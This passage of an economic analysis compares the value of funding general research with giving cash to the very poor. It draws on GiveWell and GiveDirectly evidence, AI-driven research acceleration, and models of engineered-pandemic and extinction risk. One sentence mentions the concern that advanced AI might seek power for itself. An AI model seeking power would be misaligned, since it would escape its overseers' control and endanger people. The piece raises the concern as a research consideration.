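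That is probably too harsh for research alone. American incomes also became more unequal because of tax cuts, weaker unions and trade, which an extra research dollar doesn't change. But some inventions do mainly benefit skilled workers and shareholders. The United States may also be a poor guide to the world, since incomes in China and India have grown much faster than incomes in rich countries.

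### How far technology travels

The spread of technology to poor countries is an even larger unknown. Davidson assumes that 70% of a productivity gain reaches the rest of the world, which makes a dollar of research worth 45 units. If all of the gain did, the dollar would be worth 64 units. If the gains stayed with the one person in six who lives in a high-income country, it would be worth about 11. Davidson thinks the 70% may be too low, because the model gives every country's research equal credit for moving the frontier. Much of the research outside the leading economies presumably suits local conditions already.

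Research loses much less value when a technology spreads slowly than when it never spreads. At Davidson's low discount rate, even a 50-year delay cuts the value of research by only about 10%. The loss is larger if η is above 1, because the people who use the technology will probably be richer by the time it arrives.

A steeper curve also makes it more important which people miss out. Research that never reaches the poorest tenth of the world loses a tenth of its value at η = 1 and, in the simple world described above, about a third at η = 1.5.

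Mobile phones show that technology can reach people on very low incomes. GiveDirectly sends its transfers by mobile money, which works by text message without an internet connection. It offers a phone to anyone who lacks one and deducts its price from the transfer. A donor can send $1,000 to a village in Rwanda cheaply because engineers elsewhere spent decades improving phones.

### Products that no one could buy before

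Income may also understate the benefits of research. Davidson asks readers to imagine an American earning $40,000 in 1990 who is offered two options. The first is $60,000 a year to spend only on 1990 goods at 1990 prices. The second is the average income of 2020, also about $60,000 after inflation, to spend on what was sold in 2020. He thinks the second is plausibly better because it includes smartphones and online shopping, even though some services cost more in 2020.

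Suppose this person would want $80,000 of 1990 goods to give up the 2020 shops. In that case, living standards doubled over thirty years instead of rising by half. Under logarithmic utility, the gain is 1.7 times as large, and if the same ratio applied to research generally, Davidson's 45 units would become 77. Research would match cash at $500 only if the person wanted about $98,000.

Some people would, but others mostly want housing and childcare, which new technology has done little to improve. Jones and Summers's correction for unmeasured quality, which raised their estimated return by about a third, overlaps with much of this one, so an analyst should not apply both.

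### What happens after the money is spent

GiveWell estimates that families who receive a large cash transfer spend 57% of it in the first year and save or invest the rest, though no one requires them to invest. In surveys from 2021 to 2024, 63% of GiveDirectly's recipients put some of the money into housing, 36% into livestock, 27% into education and 10% into a business.

For Kenya, GiveWell assumes that a transfer worth $488 of local purchasing power per person raises that person's consumption by $278 in the first year and $84 in the second. The gain then shrinks by a fifth every year, to $14 in the tenth. The gains total $641, or about $1.30 for each dollar the family receives. Because small gains add more welfare per dollar than large ones, the later years together add more welfare than the first.

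The money also reaches neighbours when families spend it. In western Kenya, Dennis Egger and his colleagues studied GiveDirectly transfers of about $1,000 to households with thatched roofs, a rough sign of poverty. They randomized both which villages received money and how many did in each area, so they could compare areas that received a lot of cash with areas that received little.

About eighteen months later, both recipients and neighbours who had received nothing were consuming 13% more than similar households far from the treated villages. There were about four of these neighbouring households for every recipient. The researchers estimated that each dollar produced about $2.50 of local economic activity, while prices rose by only 0.1%.

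The absence of inflation is surprising, because spending more money on the same goods should push prices up. Egger and his colleagues attribute it to spare capacity in local businesses. Shopkeepers spent only half of their time on productive work, so they could serve more customers without hiring anyone, and 40% of small businesses said they could produce 10% more at no extra cost.

GiveWell accepts only part of this result. The estimates are imprecise enough to be consistent with no benefit to neighbours, and four of the six studies of GiveDirectly that looked for such effects found none or a small loss. One of them found that, after three years, people in treated villages who received nothing were consuming 16% less than people in untreated villages. But GiveWell thinks the Egger study was better designed, and an outside reanalysis GiveWell paid for found no major problems with it.

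For Kenya, GiveWell multiplies the $2.50 by 0.7 to remove the recipients' own gains, by 0.6 for doubts about the result, by 0.8 because other places may have less spare capacity, and by another 0.8 because richer neighbours probably gain most. The product is about 0.67, so neighbours together gain about two-thirds as much as recipients. GiveWell calls these adjustments speculative.

### Infant deaths

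The same programme gave researchers an unusual chance to measure its effect on deaths. GiveDirectly made the payments from 2014 to 2017 (Lambert 2025, *Cash payments cut infant mortality in rural Kenya by half*). Edward Miguel, one of the researchers, told Lambert that child deaths are fairly rare even where the rate is high, so a small trial would not detect a change.

Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected data on more than 100,000 births across 653 villages for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives*. In households that received cash, 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday, and 45% fewer children died before age five.

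Walker and colleagues found that the benefit quickly disappeared when the money came more than three months before or after the birth. This timing suggests that the cash reduced deaths by letting women work less and give birth in hospital. Women did about half as much work in the months around a birth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. Births also rose briefly by 10%, but extra births among families better placed to raise children cannot explain the fall in deaths, because deaths fell most in households where the pregnancy had begun before the money arrived.

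In a 2026 version of their paper, Walker and colleagues report that infant death rates largely returned to their earlier level after the transfers ended. But a child who survived because of the cash can live for decades, which is a lasting benefit even if the programme does not protect babies born later.

Walker and colleagues think cash may be a cost-effective way to save children in such places. GiveWell disagrees about cash sent to everyone, because each transfer is expensive and most households do not have a birth within three months of receiving it. GiveWell halves the measured effect, and says even the full effect would make little difference to its total. It could be right about cash sent to everyone, and cash could still be a cost-effective way to save children if a programme sent it to pregnant women.

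### Do the gains last?

Follow-up studies disagree about how long recipients stay better off. The table gives the difference between recipients and comparison households, who received nothing.

| Programme | Time since the cash | Recipients' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, about $700 a household | 9 months | 22% higher spending |
| Same households | 3 years | 9%, not statistically significant |
| Rwanda, about $500 a household | 13 months | 30% higher spending |
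| Kenya, about $1,000 a household | 2 years | 6% higher consumption |
| Kenya, $1,000 (Egger and colleagues) | 19 months | 13% higher spending |
| Same study, unpublished | 5 to 7 years | 12% higher spending |
| Ethiopia, $300 to unemployed young people | 5 years | almost none in earnings |
| Uganda, about $400 to young people | 9 years | none |

In Uganda, recipients earned more for at least four years, but by the ninth year people who had not received grants had caught up. After twelve years, during the Covid-19 pandemic, men who had received grants were again doing better. According to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026), these men earned 22% more and reported less food insecurity. GiveWell reads the same study as showing more work but no gain in food security, and no effects for women. GiveDirectly has an interest in the more hopeful reading,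 though it also reports the year-nine result.

If the unpublished Kenyan result holds up, it would change the assessment of what cash does in later years. By GiveWell's figures, a 12% gain is about $78 a year per person. The average person saved or invested about $210 of the transfer, so the return would be 37% a year after five to seven years. Such a return is possible for a family that previously could not afford a cow or a sewing machine, but it is high enough to justify GiveWell's caution. Some of the $78 may also come from selling to neighbours who received money. GiveDirectly expects ten-year results from this study within about a year.

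Better evidence on long-run effects comes from rich countries, where researchers can follow people through tax and school records. In the United States, children whose families received cash payments in the 1930s lived about a year longer. Children whose families received larger child tax credits earned 1% to 2% more as adults. These families were far richer than GiveDirectly's recipients, so the findings are more useful to a government choosing between research and cash for its own poor.

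### GiveWell's new total

In late 2024, GiveWell combined this evidence and raised its estimate for GiveDirectly's main programme to three or four times the old figure. GiveWell (2024) attributed most of the early rise to gains for neighbours, which raised the estimate for Rwanda from 1.0 to 1.9. Lower mortality then raised it to 2.2.

GiveWell measures benefits in doublings of one person's consumption for a year, each worth about 34,700 of Coefficient Giving's units. Converting its figures for Rwanda gives:

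| Source of benefit | Units per donated dollar |
|---|---|
| Recipients, first year | 85 |
| Recipients, years 2 to 10 | 114 |
| Neighbours | 126 |
| Fewer deaths | 29 |
| Other benefits, less losses such as fraud | 28 |
| Total | 382 |

The first row is close to the 100 units that Davidson uses for cash. It is lower partly because 15% of each donation pays for running the programme. He left out the effects in the other rows. Research would have to be more than eight times as good as he estimated to match the full 382 units, and more than four times as good to match the 199 that go to recipients alone.

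GiveWell's staff judge that the value of cash in Rwanda has a 50% chance of lying between about 230 and 475 units. Taking the long-run Kenyan gains at face value adds about 45% to the estimate for Rwanda, so the top of the range would rise if those gains are real. Even the bottom is well above the 135 units that research would reach if Davidson's estimate was three times too low. The ranking of research below cash to the poorest is therefore safer than it looked when the estimate counted only one year of benefits from cash.

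A dollar of cash still does only 30% to 40% as much good as GiveWell's next dollar does elsewhere. GiveWell is now paying GiveDirectly to try variations on its cash transfers. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026), its best guesses are that these variations do four to six times as much good per dollar as its old benchmark for cash. Its minimum for programmes that raise incomes is six times that benchmark.

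### Does equality help growth?

Cowen argues that growth should usually come before redistribution because small differences in the growth rate compound. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, reply that this gives little reason to put growth first unless redistribution slows growth, and they think it probably does not.

Economists have proposed that inequality could speed growth by rewarding effort and risk, or because the rich save more of their income. It could also slow growth if poor families cannot afford to educate their children, or if a wealthy elite bends laws in its own favour. Studies published between 1994 and 2014 found positive and negative effects about equally often.

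Schmidt and Juijn put most weight on an OECD study by Federico Cingano, which used unusually comparable data from rich countries. Cingano measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has everything. A one-point fall in the Gini went with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. Growth was linked to how far the poorest 40% lagged behind the rest, while the very rich pulling further ahead made no difference.

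Schmidt and Juijn argue that, over longer periods, inequality may also raise the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. Societies need trust and strong public institutions to handle a pandemic or avoid a war, and unequal societies tend to have less trust and weaker institutions. In one analysis they cite, more equal countries suffered fewer deaths in natural disasters, even after adjustment for income. They call this part of the argument somewhat speculative, and most of the evidence is correlational. Countries with good institutions may be better at both reducing inequality and preparing for disasters.

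This is a good reply to anyone who thinks equality only slows growth, but a much weaker reason to prefer cash over research. A flat income tax of 2.5%, paid back equally to everyone, would lower a Gini of 40 to 39. If Cingano's correlation were entirely causal, one year of this policy would leave the country 0.15% richer. If we count that gain for 38 years, as we do for research gains that fade, it adds about 2 units for every dollar the tax moves. If the gain lasted forever and δ were 0.2%, it would add 30 units, still fewer than Davidson's 45 for research.

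Schmidt and Juijn also limit their argument to income gaps within rich countries. A donation from Ohio to a village in Rwanda barely changes the distribution of income in Ohio, so the case for it must depend on its effects in Rwanda.

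## How future research effort changes the worth of research now

A dollar spent on research is worth less the more research other people do afterward, because they would soon have found the same ideas anyway.

Davidson shows this with an example that measures research in researcher-years, or one person working for one year. He assumes that one more researcher-year finds roughly 1 / (researcher-years so far) new ideas, each of which raises productivity by 1%. Suppose the world has done 100 researcher-years by 1900, and a donor pays for one more. It yields a hundredth of an idea, so productivity is 0.01% higher. By 2000 the world has done 1,000 researcher-years, or 1,001 with the donor's. The donor's researcher-year now leaves the world only a thousandth of an idea ahead, so productivity is only 0.001% higher.

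If the world had done 10,000 researcher-years of work by 2000, the gain would be only 0.0001%. A donor who expects a boom in research should therefore value general research today less, although investors usually see an industry's expected growth as a reason to invest.

This reasoning assumes that the donor's dollar has no effect on how much research other people do later. When that assumption is false, research can be worth far more.

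### Other futures

In Davidson's main estimate, the world's population levels off while research's share of world output rises from 2.3% now to 6% in 2100 and eventually 30%. Productivity growth still slows towards zero, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of researchers cannot rise forever.

He used a simpler calculation to test other future scenarios. If research costs 2% of income and raises incomes by 1% a year, spending an extra 1% of income on research for one year raises incomes by 0.5%. He added up the gains over 100 or 500 years without discounting. The table gives the total gain per research dollar, in average-income dollars and before his adjustments for credit, spread and capital.

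| Future | What happens to the 0.5% gain | Total over 100 years | Over 500 years | Multiplier, 100 years | Multiplier, 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort stays level | Halves after 15 years, then 30, then 60 | 22 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Research share keeps rising | Halves every 15 years | 15 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ideas stop getting harder | Never shrinks | up to 50 | up to 250 | up to 2.3 | up to 6.6 |
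| Population keeps growing | Halves every 15 years, but reaches twice as many people | up to 50 | up to 250 | up to 2.3 | up to 6.6 |

The two time limits give much the same results as the two rates of pure time preference in earlier sections. Discounting at 1.5% a year gives multipliers of about 0.75 for a rising share and 2.2 for a permanent gain, close to those in the 100-year column. At 0.2% they are about 0.4 and 7.7, close to those in the 500-year column.

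A multiplier of 0.4 would cut the value of research from 45 units per dollar to 18. Davidson doesn't apply it because his main estimate already includes a thirteen-fold rise in research's share of output. If that rise is too large, research today is worth more than he estimates.

If ideas stopped getting harder to find, the value of research would rise from 45 units to about 300. He finds that future implausible, though the newer evidence on patents is a reason to give it somewhat more weight. Each 10% chance of it adds about 25 units to the expected value of research, so the chance would have to be about 22% for research to match the 100 units of the simplest cash estimate. Even if that future were certain, research would be worth less than the 382 units that GiveWell's figures imply for cash in Rwanda.

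### How many people will there be?

Davidson's population path, which reaches 11 billion in 2100 and stays there, now looks too high. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an even smaller population. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they argue that the world's fertility has probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population constant. Of the 236 countries and territories they studied, the local trend was downward in 219, and none were levelling off. They project that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report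 on the paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

What happens after the world population peaks matters more to a donor who barely discounts the future. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes how the demographer Samir KC extended several standard scenarios to 2300. In the central scenario, the population falls by 58% after 2100, to about 4.2 billion. The others range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

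If the central scenario is right, fewer people will benefit from today's research than Davidson assumed. Applying the scenario's population figures to his shrinking gap, with welfare discounted at 0.2% a year, lowers the value of research by roughly a fifth. A smaller population would also do less research, so the gap would shrink more slowly, which would offset part of that loss.

The multipliers for a growing population require the population to double every 15 years, which would put about 800 billion people on Earth within a century, far more than in any of these scenarios. If the population instead grew by 0.5% a year and the share of people doing research stayed constant, it would reach 100 billion in 500 years, and the multipliers would be only about 1.1 over 100 years and 1.4 over 500. Davidson left this future out of his main estimate because its value comes from tiny benefits to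 an enormous population centuries from now. He also notes that having so many people would raise the value of anything else with lasting benefits.

### Why research in 1800 was worth a hundred times more

Two things explain Davidson's estimate that a year of one person's work in 1800 did about a hundred times as much good as a year of research does now. The simpler is that far fewer people did research then. He thinks the share of output going to research was at least 20 to 30 times smaller than today. Growth in the number of American researchers since 1930, combined with two estimates for earlier periods, suggests it was 36 to 96 times smaller. Using that range would make research in 1800 about 1.5 to 4 times more valuable than he estimates.

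The other explanation is that early research led to more research later. Early successes persuaded people that research was worth paying for. Better farming also let the same land feed more people, and some of them became researchers.

Davidson drops the assumption that later research effort is fixed. One extra year of work in 1800 moves technology ahead by a millionth of a year. He assumes that the population and the number of researchers then also reach each later level a millionth of a year sooner. Later research does not shrink the gain, because all of it happens earlier too.

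The hundredfold figure is cautious in some ways. It values the earlier arrival of modern incomes only for the billion people alive in 1800, and it compares years of work instead of dollars, although a dollar bought much more of a researcher's time then. But it relies on the very strong assumption that research effort depends only on technology. Wars, laws and the growth of universities also affected when research happened. If they would have kept much of the later research on its original schedule, the extra year of research in 1800 was worth much less.

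Davidson thinks both links are weaker now. Funders already know that research is worth funding, and family size depends much more on people's choices than on the food supply. The old pattern can still hold in a small field with room to grow. For instance, early research on solar panels may have made it profitable sooner for companies to do their own. Faster growth in poorer countries may also lead them to spend more on research.

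The effect can also go in the opposite direction. If a funder supports only projects above some standard, a donor who pays for a good project now leaves one fewer for that funder to support later. Davidson makes no adjustment in either direction.

### If AI does the research

Past inventions such as computers made researchers more productive, but never by enough to keep growth steady without more researchers. Davidson considers a technology that would do so, and the leading candidate is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do research on its own. The technology's effect on the value of research today depends on whether today's research changes the date it arrives.

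Suppose first that it does not. In one of Open Philanthropy's examples, the world does 1,000 researcher-years of research by 2100 without the technology and 9,000 with it. An extra researcher-year funded by a donor is then worth a thousandth of an idea in 2100 without the technology, but only a nine-thousandth with it.

The table puts the same reasoning into the growth equation. It assumes that AI arrives in ten years and multiplies research effort, measured after allowing for crowding. It uses Davidson's figures for idea difficulty and the first-year yield of 13.7 cents, holds population constant, and discounts welfare at 0.2% a year.

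| Research effort from year 10 | Discounted years of benefit | Worth of a research dollar, in average-income dollars | Break-even income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 90 | 12.3 | $800 |
| 10 times today's | 25 | 3.5 | $2,900 |
| 100 times today's | 11 | 1.6 | $6,400 |

About nine of those years come before AI arrives, so a dollar spent on research today is still worth something even if research surges enormously later. It does several times as much good as a dollar left with someone on $50,000 a year, but far less than a dollar given to someone on $500.

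### If research brings the date forward

Davidson also considers the case where today's research makes later technology arrive sooner. He imagines a level of technology beyond which a constant number of researchers can keep productivity growing by 1% a year. The extra 1% of income in his earlier calculation is half a year's worth of research, so it would bring that level half a year closer and make incomes 0.5% higher in every later year. If the level is already within reach, the totals are 50 over one century and 250 over five. If the world took 50 years to get there and had doubled its yearly research by then, the extra spending would bring the date forward by only a quarter of a year.

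A technology that made people much richer would be worth more. Suppose it doubled everyone's income, and the world's $2 trillion yearly research budget could bring it forward by a year. Eight billion people would each gain 34,700 units from the extra year at double their income, which is about 140 units per research dollar. If incomes rose tenfold, the gain would be about 460 units per dollar, more than GiveWell's figures imply for cash. Open Philanthropy's report allows for gains of well over a hundred times the 45 units if research hastened a period of explosive growth.

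### How close AI research is to feeding itself

Whether such a period is near depends on how much better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this loop would accelerate progress without any growth in people or computing power. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

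- the return to research, which is how fast AI training methods improve for a given growth in research effort
- how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when training methods improve

They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to better methods at about 6.5 points on an index of AI performance. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

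Nobody has measured that figure well. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, the best models from the AI company Anthropic gained about 16 points. Early in that period, studies could not show that AI made engineers faster. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points means engineers became about 9% faster with each point, which is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

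The 9% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is an average over a period when the effect was growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point. Other evidence also suggests an upward trend. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in AI research, its model beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models.

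Cunningham and colleagues also list reasons why the loop might stall, such as shortages of chips for experiments, a lack of good data, and local opposition to data centres. They think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, AI would improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as software and mathematics, and more slowly elsewhere. The Economic Innovation Group adds that many more new ideas from AI might not raise growth much if ideas still spread slowly between firms.

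A narrow acceleration would lower the value of today's research unevenly. A donor who funds a new algorithm may be paying for something that AI would find next year. A ten-year trial of a medicine would lose less value, because cheap research labour does little to shorten the wait for patients' results.

### Where general research funding falls

Most research funding does not make AI researchers arrive any sooner, so the loss of value applies in full to, for example, a grant for crop breeding or cancer biology. The exception is spending on chips and machine learning, which is a small part of the average research dollar.

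Even money that goes straight into AI research brings a breakthrough forward very little if the field keeps growing this fast. Effort that triples every year is 27 times as large after three years. The field would then do the equivalent of 1% of this year's effort in about three hours, so adding that 1% now would bring forward a breakthrough at that time by about three hours. The gain could still be valuable if the breakthrough made billions of people much richer, but a donor can't assume that research in general is that valuable.

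So a donor who expects AI to do much of the world's research within a decade or two should value general research below Davidson's 45 units, unless a grant can speed up that change. Davidson left this possibility out of his 2022 estimate, partly because few people outside his organisation took it seriously. That reason is much weaker now that AI companies use their own models for research.

Even if research could hasten the change, Open Philanthropy preferred to spend its money on reducing the risks. Its staff who worked on the long-term future thought reducing those risks did more good than speeding up growth, given a high chance of such technology within a century. One of their concerns was that AI might seek power for itself.

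Simple arithmetic supports this preference. Suppose the technology would bring the same benefit every year for as long as civilisation lasts. At a discount rate of 0.2%, that stream is worth 500 years of benefit. Getting the technology a year sooner adds one year of benefit, and so does raising the chance of ever getting it by 0.2 percentage points. A donor may well find the second easier.

Open Philanthropy divides its money between people who focus on present needs and people who focus on the distant future. Davidson considered whether general research might be the best choice for a donor who gave some weight to both views. He concluded that it would not be, because it falls well short of the best grants on either view.

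## When research adds danger: the case against general acceleration

The comparisons with cash assume that an extra research dollar does some good, and differ only on how much. Davidson warned that this assumption might be wrong. Knowledge that helps a doctor stop a virus can also help someone build one. If the harm outweighs the good, giving a dollar to anyone does better than spending it on research.

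Clancy had a practical reason to look into this. In 2022 he took charge of Open Philanthropy's programme for making science work better, and some colleagues feared it would do harm. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he explained how that could happen. Suppose better ways of choosing grants leave science one year ahead after a decade. A cheap tool for engineering viruses that would have appeared in year ten would then appear in year nine, and the world would spend an extra year exposed to anyone who wants to misuse it.

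*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) tries to weigh that extra year against everything else that science brings. It focuses on biology because an engineered virus can spread by itself, so one person could do enormous harm. Making such a virus has so far been too hard for almost anyone acting alone, since people learn many of the techniques only by training in a laboratory. AI that teaches those techniques could remove much of that barrier. The paper leaves out the dangers of AI itself because companies drive its progress, while universities still do most of the basic work in biology.

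### Why not fund only the safe research?

A better method of peer review, or a visa reform that brings in thousands of scientists, speeds up whatever scientists choose to work on. A funder that supports either one can't exclude dangerous research from the benefits, as it can when it refuses a grant for making a virus more infectious.

Predictions about particular fields also fail after a while. Firms built chips that do many calculations at once to give gamers fast graphics, and those chips, together with the text people put on the web, made large language models possible. John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb, wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years.

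### A year without science

Clancy borrows Jones and Summers's thought experiment, in which research stops for a year, but in his version only basic science stops. His results therefore apply to a dollar spent on basic science, not to an average research dollar. The world spends about $357 billion a year on basic science, roughly 15% of all R&D.

Clancy attributes income growth of 1% a year to technology and expects the pause to remove a quarter of one year's worth of that growth, leaving everyone 0.25% poorer from then on. The pause would also set medicine back by about seven months. Both losses would come late, because he assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world.

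The benefit of pausing science for a year is that it delays what Clancy calls the "time of perils" by a year. He assumes this period starts around 2038, when new biological tools begin adding a fixed amount, d, to everyone's yearly chance of dying. The danger starts decades before the benefits because viruses cross borders much faster than inventions do.

He explains the trade-off with a parent whose child is born just as the danger begins. Let U be the welfare of one lifetime. An extra year of exposure has a chance d of killing the child, who would then never have a child of their own, so it costs 2dU. Only the grandchild lives late enough to enjoy the benefits of that year's science, which add 0.125% to lifetime welfare through income and 0.261% through health. The parent should want the science if

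2d × U < (0.125% + 0.261%) × U

which means that d must be below about 0.19%. Counting a great-grandchild as well raises the limit to about 0.26%, because another generation gains from the science.

The full model covers the whole world and discounts welfare by 2% a year. Clancy bases that rate on the risk of upheaval, not on impatience. He estimates a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, most likely through AI, that past trends are no longer a guide to a policy's effects. In this version the limit on d is 0.13%.

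### Ordinary pandemics do not reverse the result

Clancy estimates d using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which about 170 people argued over long-run dangers for months. About half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions, and the rest were specialists, including 14 in biosecurity. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the biosecurity experts gave about 10%. Clancy turned these and related answers into yearly risks of death.

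| Forecast | Extra yearly chance of death (d) | Equivalent to another 2021 of Covid-19 every | Units per dollar of science | Break-even income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | – | 69 | $700 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 48 years | 68 | $700 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 2.5 years | 48 | $1,000 |
| Limit | 0.13% | 9 months | 0 | – |

Even if the experts are right about the risk, it offsets less than a third of the value of science. In a world of 8 billion people, their forecast implies about 3 million extra deaths from one more year of exposure, and the superforecasters' forecast implies about 170,000. Those deaths would be terrible, but they come from a single year, while everyone alive in the later decades is slightly richer and healthier. For science to do more harm than good, engineered pandemics would have to kill slightly more people every year than Covid-19 did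 in 2021.

Of the 69 units, 39 come from income alone, close to Davidson's 45 for an average research dollar. Health adds 25, and the remaining 5 come from longer lives that are also richer. A second version of the model, in which medical progress keeps raising the population growth rate, gives 331 units without the danger and 239 with the experts' forecast. Clancy prefers the first version's lower figures because they fit population projections better.

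The ranking against cash barely moves, and science still falls short of the 100 units from cash to someone living on $500 a year.

### Extinction

These figures leave out the possibility that an engineered virus kills everyone, or enough people to end advanced civilisation. Clancy's 2% discount rate doesn't fit that case. Nobody can say how a change in science funding will affect people in 10,000 years, but if humanity dies out, it is easy to predict that there will be nobody. He therefore subtracts a separate cost. Leaving out a factor very close to 1, the condition for science to do net good is

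value of a year of science > extra chance of extinction × value of the long-run future

At 68 units per dollar, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the present welfare of everyone alive, or about 8 days at the experts' 48 units.

The forecasters disagree far more about extinction than about ordinary pandemics. During the time of perils, the superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 625,000, and the experts' imply 1 in 4,375, about 140 times higher. On the superforecasters' figure, science does net harm only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present world welfare (11 days × 625,000). On the experts' figure, the threshold is about 95 years (8 days × 4,375).

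Many people would readily value the future at more than 95 years of present welfare, but whether it is worth 19,000 is much harder to say. Clancy mentions Tyler Cowen's guess that about ten billion people will live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Someone who agrees should worry about extinction if the experts are right, and much less if the superforecasters are. A richer future also counts for more. Under Clancy's welfare formula, a year in a world ten times richer is worth 2.2 present years.

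Readers of *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged its treatment of the far future. One argued that if people settle space, the population could grow so much that the future passes either threshold within a century of settlement. Another replied that this assumes a world's value rises in proportion to its population, which many philosophers and most of the public don't accept. The disagreement matters because most of what extinction destroys is the lives of people not yet born. Someone who counts only people alive today would value the future at perhaps forty or fifty years of present welfare, and would favour science even on the experts' forecast.

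### Patience works against research here

Davidson's pure time preference (δ) of 0.2% represents a yearly chance of catastrophe that research can't change. If research can change it, the choice of δ affects both sides of the comparison. The table shows the extra extinction risk at which a year of science is no longer worthwhile, discounting the future at several rates and assuming a constant population and 1% income growth.

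| δ | Worth of the future, in years of present world welfare | Extinction risk at which science does no net good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 89 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.2% | 1,750 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | 1 in 730,000 |

Under the experts' forecast of 1 in 4,375, science does net good only in the top row, while under the superforecasters' forecast it does net harm only in the bottom row. For anyone whose δ is between 0.1% and 0.5%, whether science does net good depends on which forecast they believe.

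The table somewhat understates the case for science, because it keeps Clancy's 2% rate for the benefits and applies the lower rates only to extinction. Suppose δ is 0.2% for both, and a year of science adds 0.39% to welfare after the 74-year wait. If that gain lasts forever, it is worth about 1.7 years of present world welfare, compared with a loss of 0.4 years from the experts' extinction risk. If the gain shrinks by 2.4% a year, as it does when ideas get harder to find, it is worth only 0.13 years, about a third of the loss.

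Lowering δ from 1.5% to 0.1% raises the value of a fading gain by only about half, but it multiplies the value of the future by 67.

A donor who uses a very low δ to justify research over cash should therefore take the extinction forecasts more seriously than anyone else. A donor with a high δ can mostly ignore them, but for that donor, cash for the poorest does more good than research.

The case against general acceleration also depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a choice about advanced AI, which would speed up growth but raise the risk of extinction. When η is above 1, the planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast the growth. Extra consumption can then add only a limited amount to welfare, so no amount of wealth makes up for a sizeable chance of extinction. Evidence from rich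 countries points to an η of about 1.5, which makes the case stronger than it is in Clancy's logarithmic model, where η is 1.

### Experts or superforecasters

Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being closer to the truth, for three reasons.

The tournament rewarded people for predicting what others would say. Those who did this well presumably understood the opposing arguments, and they gave lower estimates of risk. Among the superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%.

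Participants who worried more about AI also seemed more pessimistic about natural disasters. The third who worried most about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the third who worried least. Asteroids have nothing to do with AI, so temperament probably explains some of the gap. People who fear catastrophes may also be more likely to become experts in them.

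The last reason is the forecasters' track record. For a 2014 report, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and there was apparently one. This is thin evidence, since a second attack would have made the estimates look much better.

Coefficient Giving's own biosecurity team thinks the forecasts that Clancy used badly underestimate the risks of the coming decades, according to Berger and Oehlsen. Berger and Oehlsen find this view unusually plausible, given the team's expertise and the evidence that has come out since 2022. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Clancy, suggested that superforecasters' skill at predicting familiar kinds of events may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The extinction forecasts are also weaker evidence than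 the others, because the organisers asked about extinction only at the end, after the debates.

### Would a delay make anyone safer?

Faster science could bring the cure sooner as well as the danger, so a year's delay may not mean one less year of danger. The argument for slowing down assumes that it does. In Clancy's example, the danger begins in 10 years and a miracle drug ends it in 30. If science goes twice as fast, the danger begins in 5 years and ends in 15, so people spend 10 years at risk instead of 20.

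Scientists can change direction quickly. Soon after Covid-19 appeared, about one new paper in twenty was about it. But the vaccines depended on decades of earlier work, and AIDS took a long time to bring under control. Extra time can also help more than new discoveries, since governments already know how to stockpile masks and set up monitoring. Clancy puts the chance that accelerating research would work at about 50%.

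Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) generalize the idea in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They point out that stopping technological progress is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet. A world that already has one runs a risk every year, and faster progress shortens this dangerous period. Richer societies are also willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

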